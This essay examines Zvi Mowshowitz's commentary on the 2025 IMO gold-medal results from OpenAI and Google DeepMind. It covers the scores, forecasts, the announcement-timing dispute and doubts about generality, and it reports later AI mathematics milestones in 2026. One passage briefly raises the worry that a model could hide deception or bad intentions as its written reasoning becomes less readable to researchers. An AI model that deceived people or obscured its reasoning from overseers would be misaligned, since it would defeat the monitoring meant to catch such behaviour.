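# Zvi Mowshowitz on the 2025 IMO gold results and the year's other AI milestones

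## What did the two AI systems achieve, and how surprising was it?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for secondary-school students. In July 2025, the AI developers OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that one of their systems had reached a gold-medal score on that year's problems. Both systems were large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict text and can then answer questions or write proofs. The results set off a long public argument about how much they proved and whether AI progress was stalling.

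Zvi Mowshowitz follows that argument in his newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He once competed in mathematics contests and in the card game Magic: The Gathering, and he now writes mainly about AI. His posts are long and consist largely of other people's remarks, many from social media, with his own comments in between. He goes on to reject many of the remarks he quotes. "Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold" came out on 22 July 2025, the day after Google's announcement. He returned to the subject on 9 September in "Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

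### The contest and the scores

IMO contestants sit two exams on consecutive days. In each, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems using only pen and paper. The problems cover algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and require only techniques that a good school student has met. Each answer is a written proof worth up to seven points, so the maximum score is 42.

The 2025 contest took place on Australia's Sunshine Coast, with papers on 15 and 16 July. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) gives the medal boundaries as 35 points for gold (the equivalent of five complete solutions), 28 for silver and 19 for bronze. The two AI systems and all three British gold medallists got full marks on problems 1 to 5 and no marks on problem 6. Five students solved all six problems and scored 42, according to NDTV's *Humans outshine Google and OpenAI AI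 at prestigious math olympiad*.

Mowshowitz put the AI scores at the 92nd percentile of contestants. The IMO's *Results* show 72 golds among 630 contestants, or 11.4%, the largest share since 1981. The AI systems' score of 35 therefore beat 558 students, or 88.6% of the field. Counting half of the 46 students who also scored 35 as below the AI systems raises that to 581, or 92.2%. Mowshowitz doesn't show his calculation, and he may have started from the usual rule that about one contestant in twelve wins gold, but his figure is defensible either way. The percentile understates the achievement in one respect, because countries send their best students. Mowshowitz quotes Nat McAleese's estimate that perhaps 20 of the 17 million Americans in the last four years of school are at gold level, or about one in a million.

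### What each lab disclosed

Google DeepMind used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini model for hard problems. Deep Think explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before it answers, whereas an ordinary reasoning model works through a problem in one long chain of thought. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) calls Deep Think's approach parallel thinking. Google also trained this version further on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data, using reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and strengthens the better ones. It gave the model a curated set of high-quality worked solutions and put general hints on tackling IMO problems in its instructions. Mowshowitz thought this help was modest, orders of magnitude less than human contestants' preparation.

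IMO coordinators, who mark the students' scripts, graded Google's proofs by the same criteria. Chen (2025), a coordinator in both 2024 and 2025, explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that they use a marking scheme, fixed before the exam, which sets out what typical kinds of partial progress are worth. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, called the solutions "astonishing in many respects" and said that the graders found most of them easy to follow. But he also said that the organisation could not validate the methods, the amount of computing or the absence of human involvement, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*.

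OpenAI's system was an experimental reasoning model that the company did not plan to release for several months. Alexander Wei, who led the small team behind it, announced the result in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 19 July in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. The model took the two exam papers under the students' time limits, read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without internet access or other tools. Wei's colleague Noam Brown said it thought for hours, whereas OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had thought for seconds.

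OpenAI did not take part in the IMO's official grading. It recruited three former IMO medallists, who marked each proof independently and then all had to agree on the score, according to the fuller text of Wei's statement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, a LessWrong discussion thread. That is weaker evidence than a verdict from the coordinators, and with a score of 35, losing one point would have meant silver. Mowshowitz nevertheless mostly trusted the score because OpenAI had published the proofs, and he reasoned that somebody would already have found any error serious enough to lose a point. He was more careful about everything that outsiders could not inspect, and neither company said how much computing it had used.

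In 2024 two specialised Google systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of that year's gold boundary. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which software can check every step of a proof, and then translate the proofs back. The computation took two to three days, so the score would not have counted under exam conditions. The improvement from 28 points to 35 was a smaller change than the fact that both labs' systems now worked from the same paper as the students and finished it in the same time. (A smaller company, Harmonic, also solved the first five problems in 2025, but with formal proofs in the older style, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025).) Mowshowitz, too, thought the medal mattered less than the labs' claim to have won it with general-purpose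 methods.

### What forecasters had expected

According to Mowshowitz, traders on prediction markets had thought a gold in 2025 unlikely, but the surviving prices show only mild doubt. On Manifold, where people bet play money on future events, a market on the 2025 contest, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, stood at 38% in a copy made no later than 9 July. Another, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, stood at 45% in a copy made no later than 12 July. Commenters on the LessWrong thread recalled that the price had once been around 85% and had fallen as the year went on.

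They had some reason to lean that way. LLMs had become good at contests that ask only for a number, but they wrote poor proofs. Leading models scored below 5% on the 2025 USAMO, the American national olympiad, when its problems appeared in March. By the eve of the IMO, the best general-purpose LLMs could solve two of the six, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. Publicly available models also scored poorly on the IMO problems themselves; xAI's Grok 4, for example, got 11.9%. These results came out just before OpenAI's announcement, and Mowshowitz took some pleasure in the timing, since sceptics were still citing them when the news broke.

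A few people had expected a gold, though from a different kind of system. Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI had given AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, nearly all of it from the case where the exam problems happened to suit it. Burnham was pleased with the forecast afterwards but admitted not expecting LLMs to get this good at proofs so soon. Forecasts of "an AI gold" often didn't specify the kind of system, so they could be right about the medal without anticipating that an LLM would win it.

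Mowshowitz reproduced a list of median forecasts for the first AI gold. The median was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, then 2028, and 2026 by July 2024. The forecasting site Metaculus also had a median of 2026 at one point for *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), but that question requires the AI's code to be public, so neither winning system would qualify. The list still shows that most of the surprise, measured from 2021, came before the 2025 contest began.

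Forecasts from 2022 look much worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity that the institute held with 169 people from June to October of that year, before ChatGPT's release. Some were experts in the relevant subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments across many subjects. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025, while domain experts gave it 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

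In the September post, Mowshowitz used these numbers to attack superforecasters, who in his view reliably expect AI to move too slowly and give no good reason for it. He imagined the best of them keeping a rock on the desk, inscribed "nothing ever changes", to stop themselves from getting excited. Of the 2.3% forecast, he wrote, "you are not serious people". He anticipated the reply that a 2% event happens 2% of the time, and conceded that tournament incentives may well reward people who follow the rock.

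The reply deserves more weight than he gave it, at least for the olympiad alone. An event given a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries, so a single occurrence can't show whether the forecast was bad or the forecaster was unlucky. Four misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to bad luck. If the four outcomes had been independent, together they would have been about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But all four had the same cause, the unexpectedly fast progress of LLMs, so the evidence is a good deal weaker than that.

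Mowshowitz's criticism of the superforecasters holds up for AI questions but goes too far as a judgment of superforecasters in general, because their caution did not hurt them on every topic. Across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, they were about as accurate as the experts. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, but the superforecasters were less so. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

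### The Yudkowsky–Christiano bet

Mowshowitz pointed out that even two people who had thought about AI for many years gave it only a modest chance of winning gold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long warned that AI could advance in sudden jumps. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, expected smoother progress. In November 2021 they looked for near-term questions on which they disagreed, and the IMO was one of the few they found.

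In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded that Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI winning gold by the end of 2025 at 16% or more, while Christiano put it at 8% or less. He separately put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025 at under 4%. They bet no money, but if an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit as a forecaster.

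The one bit comes from comparing the probabilities the two men gave to the outcome. Yudkowsky gave the gold 16% and Christiano 8%, a likelihood ratio of 2, and the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1. An observer who had trusted the two men equally would, under this rule, now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI had won gold, the comparison would have been between Christiano's 92% and Yudkowsky's 84%, a ratio of about 1.1, which would have given Christiano roughly an eighth of a bit. The two amounts differ so much because both men thought a gold improbable, and a forecaster gets little credit for being slightly more confident that an unlikely thing will not happen.

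Even a one-bit update may be too large. A commenter objected that neither man had studied the question for long and suggested shifting the weights by about 5%. Christiano largely agreed and moved the doubling rule to a footnote. He later explained on the Manifold page that his first guess had been far lower and that he had raised it within a week after looking at real problems and medal boundaries. He added that he had probably kept the final number down because he wanted to stay consistent. The bet therefore partly measured Christiano's feel for olympiad problems rather than any theory of AI.

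Before the 2025 contest, Christiano had also published rules for settling the bet. The AI had to exist before the exam papers did and finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours. It could generate many candidate proofs, as long as it chose one to submit. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. The announced results fit these terms, and according to a comment under the original post, the market resolved to yes with Christiano's confirmation.

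Mowshowitz still thought the outcome was not entirely clear-cut, because of problem 6. Christiano had defined the "hardest problem" as problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, in which case it was problem 3. In 2025 problem 3 was number theory and problem 6 was combinatorics, so problem 6 counted as the hardest. Epoch AI reports that no LLM found the right final answer to it, let alone a proof. Wei said that OpenAI's model "knew" it had no correct solution.

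Christiano was right on the point he cared about most. His more confident belief had been that machines would find the hardest problems very difficult, especially one-off combinatorics puzzles, and problem 6 was one of those. But he was wrong about how an AI might win gold. He had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would get lucky in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough. Instead, LLMs won gold in a year when the cutoff was 35.

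He had said in advance that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, from 25% to 40%. It might also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI capabilities, from 30% to 50%. In odds, the first change is again a factor of two, from 1:3 to 2:3, and the second is slightly more. He added that he would raise both probabilities by less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which turned out to describe 2025 quite well. Mowshowitz observed that by the time an AI won gold, many people already put the probability of transformative AI by 2040 well above 40%, and some gave 40% for dates as early as 2029.

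## Did OpenAI announce its result too early?

OpenAI published its score on the last evening of the olympiad, while the companies that had cooperated with the organisers were holding theirs back. Critics said OpenAI had taken attention away from the students and ignored the organisers' wishes. OpenAI replied that it had waited as long as an organiser had asked. The two sides disagree about the facts less than they seem to, because they are mostly describing different conversations.

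### The order of events

Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner whom Mowshowitz quoted, said that IMO officials met the cooperating companies in person on 16 July, the second exam day, and that they agreed AI results should come out on 28 July or later. The closing ceremony took place on Saturday 19 July. The programme of the *2025 International Mathematical Olympiad Alumni Reunion* lists it at 4 p.m. local time and the closing party at 6 p.m.

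Alexander Wei announced OpenAI's result on X shortly before the party was due to start. Noam Brown said the post went up at about 1 a.m. in California, or 6 p.m. on the Sunshine Coast (quoted by Willison, 21 July). Based on the post's identification number, which encodes the time of posting, Wei posted it at 5:50 p.m. local time. By 7 p.m. someone had shared the link on a Lean users' forum, in the thread *openai claiming gold medal results* (Jiang, 2025).

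Brown's claim to have waited for the awards before posting OpenAI's result holds up. Some people complained online that OpenAI had posted before the closing ceremony, but critics who were at the contest do not support that. *IMO 2025* (2025), by an Australian grader, says the post came within an hour of the students receiving their medals. Joseph Myers, an IMO coordinator, objected that it came before the closing party. No available account gives the minute at which the ceremony ended, so a closing speech may still have been going on when OpenAI posted at 5:50, but the students already had their medals.

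Google announced on Monday 21 July, about 57 hours after OpenAI. Harmonic, the smaller company that had used formal proofs, was still waiting and had scheduled a livestream for 28 July.

| Event | Sunshine Coast time | California time |
|---|---|---|
| Closing ceremony due to start | Sat 19 July, 4 p.m. | Fri 18 July, 11 p.m. |
| Wei's post | Sat 19 July, 5:50 p.m. | Sat 19 July, 12:50 a.m. |
| Closing party due to start | Sat 19 July, 6 p.m. | Sat 19 July, 1 a.m. |
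| Google's announcement (first mention on the Lean forum) | Tue 22 July, 2:51 a.m. | Mon 21 July, 9:51 a.m. |
| Harmonic's planned livestream | Tue 29 July, 8 a.m. | Mon 28 July, 3 p.m. |

### What the IMO had asked for

Harmonic's account supports Samin's date. The company said the IMO Board had asked it and the other leading AI companies taking part to hold their results until 28 July, to protect the students' competition.

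Myers spoke to the IMO's Secretary General, Ria van Huffel, at the closing party and reported the conversation that night in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025), another thread on the Lean forum. With van Huffel's agreement, Myers wrote that the coordinators and the Jury (the national team leaders) generally thought it "rude and inappropriate" for AI developers to announce so close to the contest. The coordinators generally wanted companies to wait at least a week after the closing ceremony. Myers had not discussed this with the IMO's president and said it was not a statement on behalf of the Board.

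Brown described a different request. He said that before publishing, OpenAI spoke to one member of the IMO Board, whom he did not name, and that this person asked it to wait until after the award ceremony. He said nobody asked for a longer delay. According to one complaint that circulated online, the organisers had directly asked OpenAI not to announce immediately after the olympiad, which contradicts Brown. But its writer relied on an unnamed friend for the IMO's wishes and also claimed that OpenAI posted before the closing ceremony. The more specific accounts are compatible with Brown's. Samin's report of the 16 July meeting and Harmonic's statement concern the companies that cooperated, and OpenAI was not one of them. Myers described what coordinators thought, which is not evidence that anyone had told OpenAI.

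Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that Google had held back because of the Board's "original request" that labs wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received the acclaim they deserved. He said Google had now received permission to publish. Over the weekend, a rumour had spread that Google was only waiting for its own publicity staff. Willison repeated the rumour, then corrected it after Hassabis's explanation.

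Mowshowitz's post gives two dates for the end of the wait. In his own summary, the cooperating companies had agreed to hold off until "the following Monday", 21 July, when Google announced. Soon afterwards, he quotes a message from Samin that gives 28 July, a week later, as the earliest date. The later date has better support, since Harmonic, which had itself received the request, gave the same date. It also fits the coordinators' wish for at least a week.

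The permission Hassabis mentioned probably explains the difference. The IMO seems to have set 28 July for everyone and then let Google publish early, perhaps because OpenAI had already announced its result. Hassabis did not give that reason, however, and he described the request as a set of conditions with no date, so the Board may simply have decided that Google had met them. Either way, Mowshowitz seems to have mistaken the day Google published for the day the companies had agreed to publish.

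The word "agreed" may be too strong. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* says that no formal agreements or regulations governed AI participation. Samin's meeting could still have produced an informal understanding, and both Hassabis and Harmonic called it a request.

### Why OpenAI was outside the process

Brown said that about two months before the contest, the IMO emailed OpenAI about taking part in a version that used Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and Brown said the IMO never approached it about a natural-language option. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Brown gave the same reason for avoiding Lean, explaining that the team wanted methods that would carry over to problems that are hard to write in a formal language.

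Coordinators did grade Google's ordinary-language proofs, so by July there was some way to have such proofs marked. Samin quoted an unnamed person involved in the arrangements, who expected that OpenAI could have joined the 16 July meeting if it had contacted the IMO in advance. Myers had similarly written on 28 June, before anyone had results to announce, that developers who wanted independent marking should have approached the organisers "some time ago".

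An email might not have been enough. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, wrote to the organisers well before the contest to suggest an official Lean translation of the problems, and by late June they had not replied to the suggestion. But OpenAI was in a better position than Buzzard, because the IMO had already written to it.

### Mowshowitz's verdict

Mowshowitz thought how OpenAI announced the result mattered much less than the result itself. He largely cleared the company, saying it had broken no agreement or promise and, strictly speaking, owed the IMO and the students nothing. He supposed that the news had, on balance, brought the students more attention.

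He still called the episode "a meaningful failure to properly honor the competition and process". OpenAI had also denied outsiders a proper chance to verify the result, and he thought it should have recognized both problems at the time. He was more understanding because this was a small team's last-minute effort, but concluded that it was "still not great".

Mowshowitz therefore waited to publish until Google had announced, and he put Google's result ahead of OpenAI's in the post, although he thought OpenAI's was probably the more meaningful achievement. He also partly blamed Google for losing the spotlight, which he saw as another case of its poor marketing. That is a little unfair if Google was quiet because the IMO had asked it to be.

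### OpenAI's defence

Brown's defence answers the charge that OpenAI broke a promise, but not whether it was considerate enough. OpenAI consulted one board member about the earliest acceptable time and then published almost as soon as that time arrived. It could have asked what the other companies were doing. The expectation that labs would hold back also predated 2025. Oliver Nash, who worked on Google DeepMind's 2024 entry, recalled in Jiang's thread that the team committed to share nothing until that year's competition was over, because it was an event for children.

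The small team is a better excuse for OpenAI's staying outside the IMO's process than for the timing of its announcement. Three people did the core work, and Wei said in the Sequoia Capital interview that the final push had lasted only a couple of months. Sheryl Hsu, the third member, recalled that the model still had to improve quite a bit a month or two before the contest. Wei called the project a "mad dash" in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). So when the IMO emailed OpenAI, the company did not yet have a system it could be confident of entering. By 19 July it had its proofs and its graders' verdict, and waiting another week would have taken no extra work.

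Mowshowitz was right that OpenAI passed up useful verification, though the official process was less orderly than the word "official" suggests. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes representatives of AI companies walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to mark proofs on the spot. Normally coordinators settle marks in discussion with team leaders and with one another. The grader who wrote *IMO 2025* called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". That goes too far for Google's score, since the IMO's president publicly confirmed it. But announcing later would not by itself have made OpenAI's score easier to check. OpenAI would have had to submit its proofs to the IMO.

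Mowshowitz's guess about the students is the weakest part of his lenient view. The grader thought the opposite, that the press had covered the AI results instead of the contestants. Neither offered a count of articles. Reporters would have covered the AI results anyway once Google and Harmonic published, so the early post mainly deprived the students of a week of attention to themselves. The IMO itself also mentioned AI on the closing day, when it issued a statement welcoming AI companies to a fringe event and saying that their private tests on the problems would be of great interest.

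### The case that it was marketing

Others judged OpenAI more harshly. A LessWrong commenter on *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* described a "desperate rush" that avoided stealing the spotlight only in the barest technical sense. Buzzard called the early announcement "quite distasteful" in *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (Asher, 2025). Myers thought it reflected a common attitude among AI companies that they may take whatever they can get. As another example, Myers said that AI data scrapers had overloaded the contest's scoring system and forced the organisers to take down the public scoreboard. Myers did not say whose scrapers they were, so the example is weak evidence about OpenAI in particular.

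The timing of the post gives the marketing explanation some support. OpenAI had little reason to publish at 12:50 a.m. on a Saturday unless it wanted to beat a rival. It may have known that it had one, since a screenshot of a chat suggesting that Google DeepMind had won gold was on X more than nine hours before Wei's post, though there is no evidence that Wei's team had seen it. Wei also used the announcement to say that GPT-5, the company's next major model, was coming soon.

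Other details look less like a planned campaign. Wei congratulated the contestants in his announcement, and the team published the model's proofs in their original, awkward style. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Brown said the team had considered having ChatGPT make the proofs more readable but posted the originals for transparency. He also said the result had surprised people inside OpenAI.

OpenAI's wish to be first probably explains the hour of its announcement better than its team's size does, and Mowshowitz could have been somewhat stricter about that. Otherwise, his verdict fits the evidence better than the claim that OpenAI defied the IMO, because nobody has shown that OpenAI knew about the 28 July date. The harm went beyond OpenAI's own post. The grader said that competing companies then rushed to announce, and linked the requests for marking at the closing party to OpenAI's news.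 On the Lean forum, two members had proposed waiting to discuss OpenAI's model until the other results were out, as a courtesy to the students. Google announced its result less than 17 hours later, and another member asked whether the embargo was over.

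## How much did the medals show about AI reasoning?

Mowshowitz wrote that a gold medal on its own was "surprising but not that big a deal". He was impressed instead by the labs' claim that general-purpose LLMs, working without tools, had become much better at hard-to-verify tasks, those that no simple automatic check can grade. He expected this improvement to bring large gains in other kinds of reasoning, but admitted nobody yet knew how far it would carry over.

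### Why proofs are harder to train on than answers

In the AIME, an American math contest that AI developers often use as a test, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. During reinforcement learning, software can compare a model's answer with the correct one and strengthen whatever produced a match. The check takes very little computation, and a random guess has only a one in a thousand chance of being right. But faulty reasoning that reaches the right number earns the same reward as sound reasoning, so this training may teach a model little about what a complete argument looks like.

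An olympiad proof can run to several pages, and two correct proofs of the same result may have little in common. Brown said that experts take hours to grade them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who had described the same difficulty on a podcast in June 2025: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those."

Lean avoids the problem by having software grade proofs, but Wei told Sequoia Capital that informal reasoning covers much more of the world. In his announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, he credited advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and in test-time compute, the computing a model uses while it works on a problem. He did not explain how OpenAI had scored proofs during training, which an outsider would most need to know to judge the claim.

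### How much of OpenAI's account to believe

Mowshowitz mostly trusted OpenAI's reported score of 35, since the proofs were public. He had no proof that OpenAI hadn't cheated, but he thought the chance that it had was "quite low". He wrote that OpenAI had misled people before, but that this kind of lie would be out of character. He also saw little incentive for it to cheat, since someone might expose it and the company would later have to deliver models that lived up to the claim.

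Mowshowitz thought the claim most open to doubt was that the method was general. He had only OpenAI's word for this, which he was "mostly inclined" to accept. He believed that the researchers had used an approach they considered general and expected to work elsewhere. The result didn't feel fake to him, but he acknowledged that the method might transfer poorly to other subjects.

That is a reasonable order of confidence, though his most important claim has the least support. The arguments that OpenAI didn't cheat show that its staff were probably sincere, but they could still be wrong about how far a new technique will generalize.

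OpenAI's own statements also limit what "general" can mean here. Brown said that the preceding months' work had included collecting and training on high-quality mathematical data. Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher, said the company had done "very little IMO-specific work", which implies it had done some. OpenAI was claiming that its training method should work in many subjects, even though this model had some preparation in mathematics. Google's result was weaker evidence of generality because Google gave its model extra training on theorem-proving and hints for the IMO.

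### Tao's objection about test conditions

Tao warned that a contest score means little unless people know the conditions behind it. He imagined an olympiad team leader who gives students several days for each problem, or puts them in a machine that speeds up time. The leader might let all six work together, steer them away from dead ends and submit only the best of their attempts. If nothing worked, the team could withdraw without anyone learning that it had entered. Students who might miss a bronze medal under normal rules could then reliably win gold. He said he would not comment on self-reported results whose methods the companies had not disclosed in advance.

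Mowshowitz accepted the objection but thought it mattered mainly for comparing AI systems with each other. He likened Tao's criticism to grading the grammar of a talking horse. He argued that 99.99% of school students would still almost always score zero if they had nearly all the advantages Tao listed at once, excluding internet searches, proof software and hints that amount to part of the answer. He also thought it was fair to run many copies of a model in parallel, since AI systems can do that in real use too.

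His reply works for the question of whether an LLM can solve such problems at all, but less well for his main claim, because extra computing and a better procedure could explain some of what he credited to a new training method. There was already evidence of this in July 2025. MathArena, a project that tests models on new contest problems, had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose the best of 32 attempts at each answer, and the model averaged 13 points out of 42. According to Gary Marcus in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang then got the same publicly available model to solve the first five problems with a multi-step prompting procedure. They had to include problem-specific hints in two cases, so their result isn't equal to the labs'. Still, changing the procedure took one model from well below a bronze medal to five solved problems, which is the kind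 of difference Tao had described.

### Burnham's objection about the problems

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued on 7 August that the 2025 problems were badly suited to revealing anything new. He relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. The ratings run from 5 for an easy olympiad problem to 50 for one that Chen calls "brutal".

| Problem | Subject | Chen's rating | Burnham's description |
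|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | One insight is enough |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | A long grind |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | The obvious approach works |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Straightforward, with many cases |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | The obvious approach works |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Needs creativity and abstraction |

An olympiad normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, the first five were rated 25 or lower for difficulty and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems in that time were rated 50. AI systems had already solved harder problems than the first five: Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the American olympiad by May 2025, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The medals therefore showed that the new systems' ability was between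 25 and 50, a range that already included the older systems.

Burnham also read the proofs and found no abilities that existing models hadn't already shown. In problem 1, a person can see that removing one line from a triangular arrangement leaves a smaller arrangement of the same kind. Chen's solution makes this step in a sentence, but both AI systems needed paragraphs of algebra. Burnham took this as a sign that LLMs still lacked spatial intuition and had made up for the lack by thinking for longer.

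Mowshowitz had already conceded part of this, writing that Problem 3 was unusually easy for its position and that the scores were therefore perhaps not that impressive relative to expectations. In Mowshowitz's favor, Burnham considered the systems' reliability a real advance on a hard-to-verify task. Each system submitted one proof per problem, and Epoch AI found no logical gap in any of the five. A model with equal and independent chances on the five problems would need to solve each about 87% of the time to have an even chance of solving them all. The medals were better evidence that LLMs had become dependable at moderately hard proofs than that they could now do harder ones.

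### Was there any evidence of generality?

Marcus, a longtime critic of LLMs, wrote his assessment with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. They called the results "awfully impressive" but pointed out that neither company had explained why its system did so much better than earlier LLMs. They saw little reason, without an explanation, to assume that the techniques would work on any other kind of problem.

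OpenAI soon offered some evidence from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, where its entry scored at gold level and ranked sixth against 330 human participants. Brown said the entry's best core model was the one that had won the mathematics gold, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score*. OpenAI had not trained a model specifically for the contest. Tworek had also said that the IMO result, the company's ChatGPT agent and a second-place finish in another programming contest all came from the same reinforcement learning system, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*.

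This partly answers Marcus, since the model was clearly not limited to olympiad mathematics. But programs can be scored automatically, so a programming contest doesn't test whether the new method helps with work that is hard to verify. Success at writing a legal argument or planning an experiment would have been closer to what Mowshowitz predicted.

### The odd style of OpenAI's proofs

Google's proofs read like ordinary mathematical writing, while OpenAI's used clipped fragments such as "impossible. So cannot. So indeed". Davis compared OpenAI's proofs to an informal talk by an inexperienced speaker who keeps muttering reassurances. They could also be hard to follow. OpenAI's solution to problem 2 turned the figure into algebra and worked through more than 300 lines of it, whereas Google's gave a classical geometric argument.

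Marcus and Davis thought the style suggested that the system was not a standard LLM, so they doubted it would be as widely useful as one. But Mowshowitz thought the strange prose made it more believable that OpenAI was doing something new, though he granted that heavy training on one kind of task might instead have made the model less general. The prose also worried him because researchers can look for signs of deception or bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but only while they can still understand it.

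A LessWrong commenter replied that both sides were reading too much into the style. The commenter argued that reinforcement learning produces such text by default and that developers have to train models separately to write readably. The commenter cited DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model trained by reinforcement learning without first imitating worked examples. Its developers complained of its "poor readability". Wei gave Sequoia Capital a similar explanation, calling the style "a little atrocious" and saying that his small team hadn't worked hard on readability but knew how to improve it.

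If the commenter is right, the style is very weak evidence of whether the method was new or general. Mowshowitz's safety concern remains, because a default that makes reasoning harder to read is worse than a quirk of one model. Brown couldn't follow the mathematics in this case, but the reasoning was still readable enough to tell how the model was doing. It often wrote "good" when it was confident and used many question marks when it wasn't.

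### Doubts about research mathematics

Kevin Buzzard did not expect a machine that could solve olympiad problems to be useful in research. He said that when he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate with an IMO gold medal, he was in no position to help the mathematicians there. He called it "a big open question" whether AI could go from school techniques to a deep understanding of modern ideas.

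Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was impressed by the medals but said they had "obviously not" put an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis clearly on the horizon (quoted in Willison, 2025). Contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt listed obstacles such as long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data, but acknowledged that some of them might soon be overcome.

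Mowshowitz called this "entirely fair", though he expected AI to keep moving to longer problems. Wei, from OpenAI's team, estimated that a research result takes about a thousand times as long as an olympiad problem. He described the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, as "still very far away". But Hsu said she wouldn't be surprised if models were deriving new theorems within a year.

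### What happened next

OpenAI's technique is hard to trace into the models that the public later used, because neither Brown nor Tworek described it in enough detail for an outsider to recognise it. Brown said the company planned to build it into its models more broadly, and Tworek promised a "much better version" of the medal-winning system within months. Tworek added that it would fix only some of the limitations of current LLMs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher reveals details of new AI model with potential performance leap*. Google had publicly released a version of Deep Think by early August 2025, but it was not the one that won gold.

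AI's mathematical ability improved very quickly. The best score on the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

In March 2025, Litt offered three-to-one odds that AI would not be able by 2030 to produce number theory papers on its own that matched those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. He conceded in August 2026, after OpenAI announced new results on ten open questions. AI had not yet met the terms, but he expected it to very soon. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, he said that some of AI's missing abilities had been easier to acquire than he expected and others had turned out to be unnecessary.

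In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The solution showed that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI wrote out the whole result in Lean, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a stronger result, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

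The famous problem in that title was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and governs how precisely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. Alpöge announced the same day, sixteen months after Litt's remark, that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that a dinner companion guessed the evening before the announcement that an AI proof was several years away.

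Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the proof itself.

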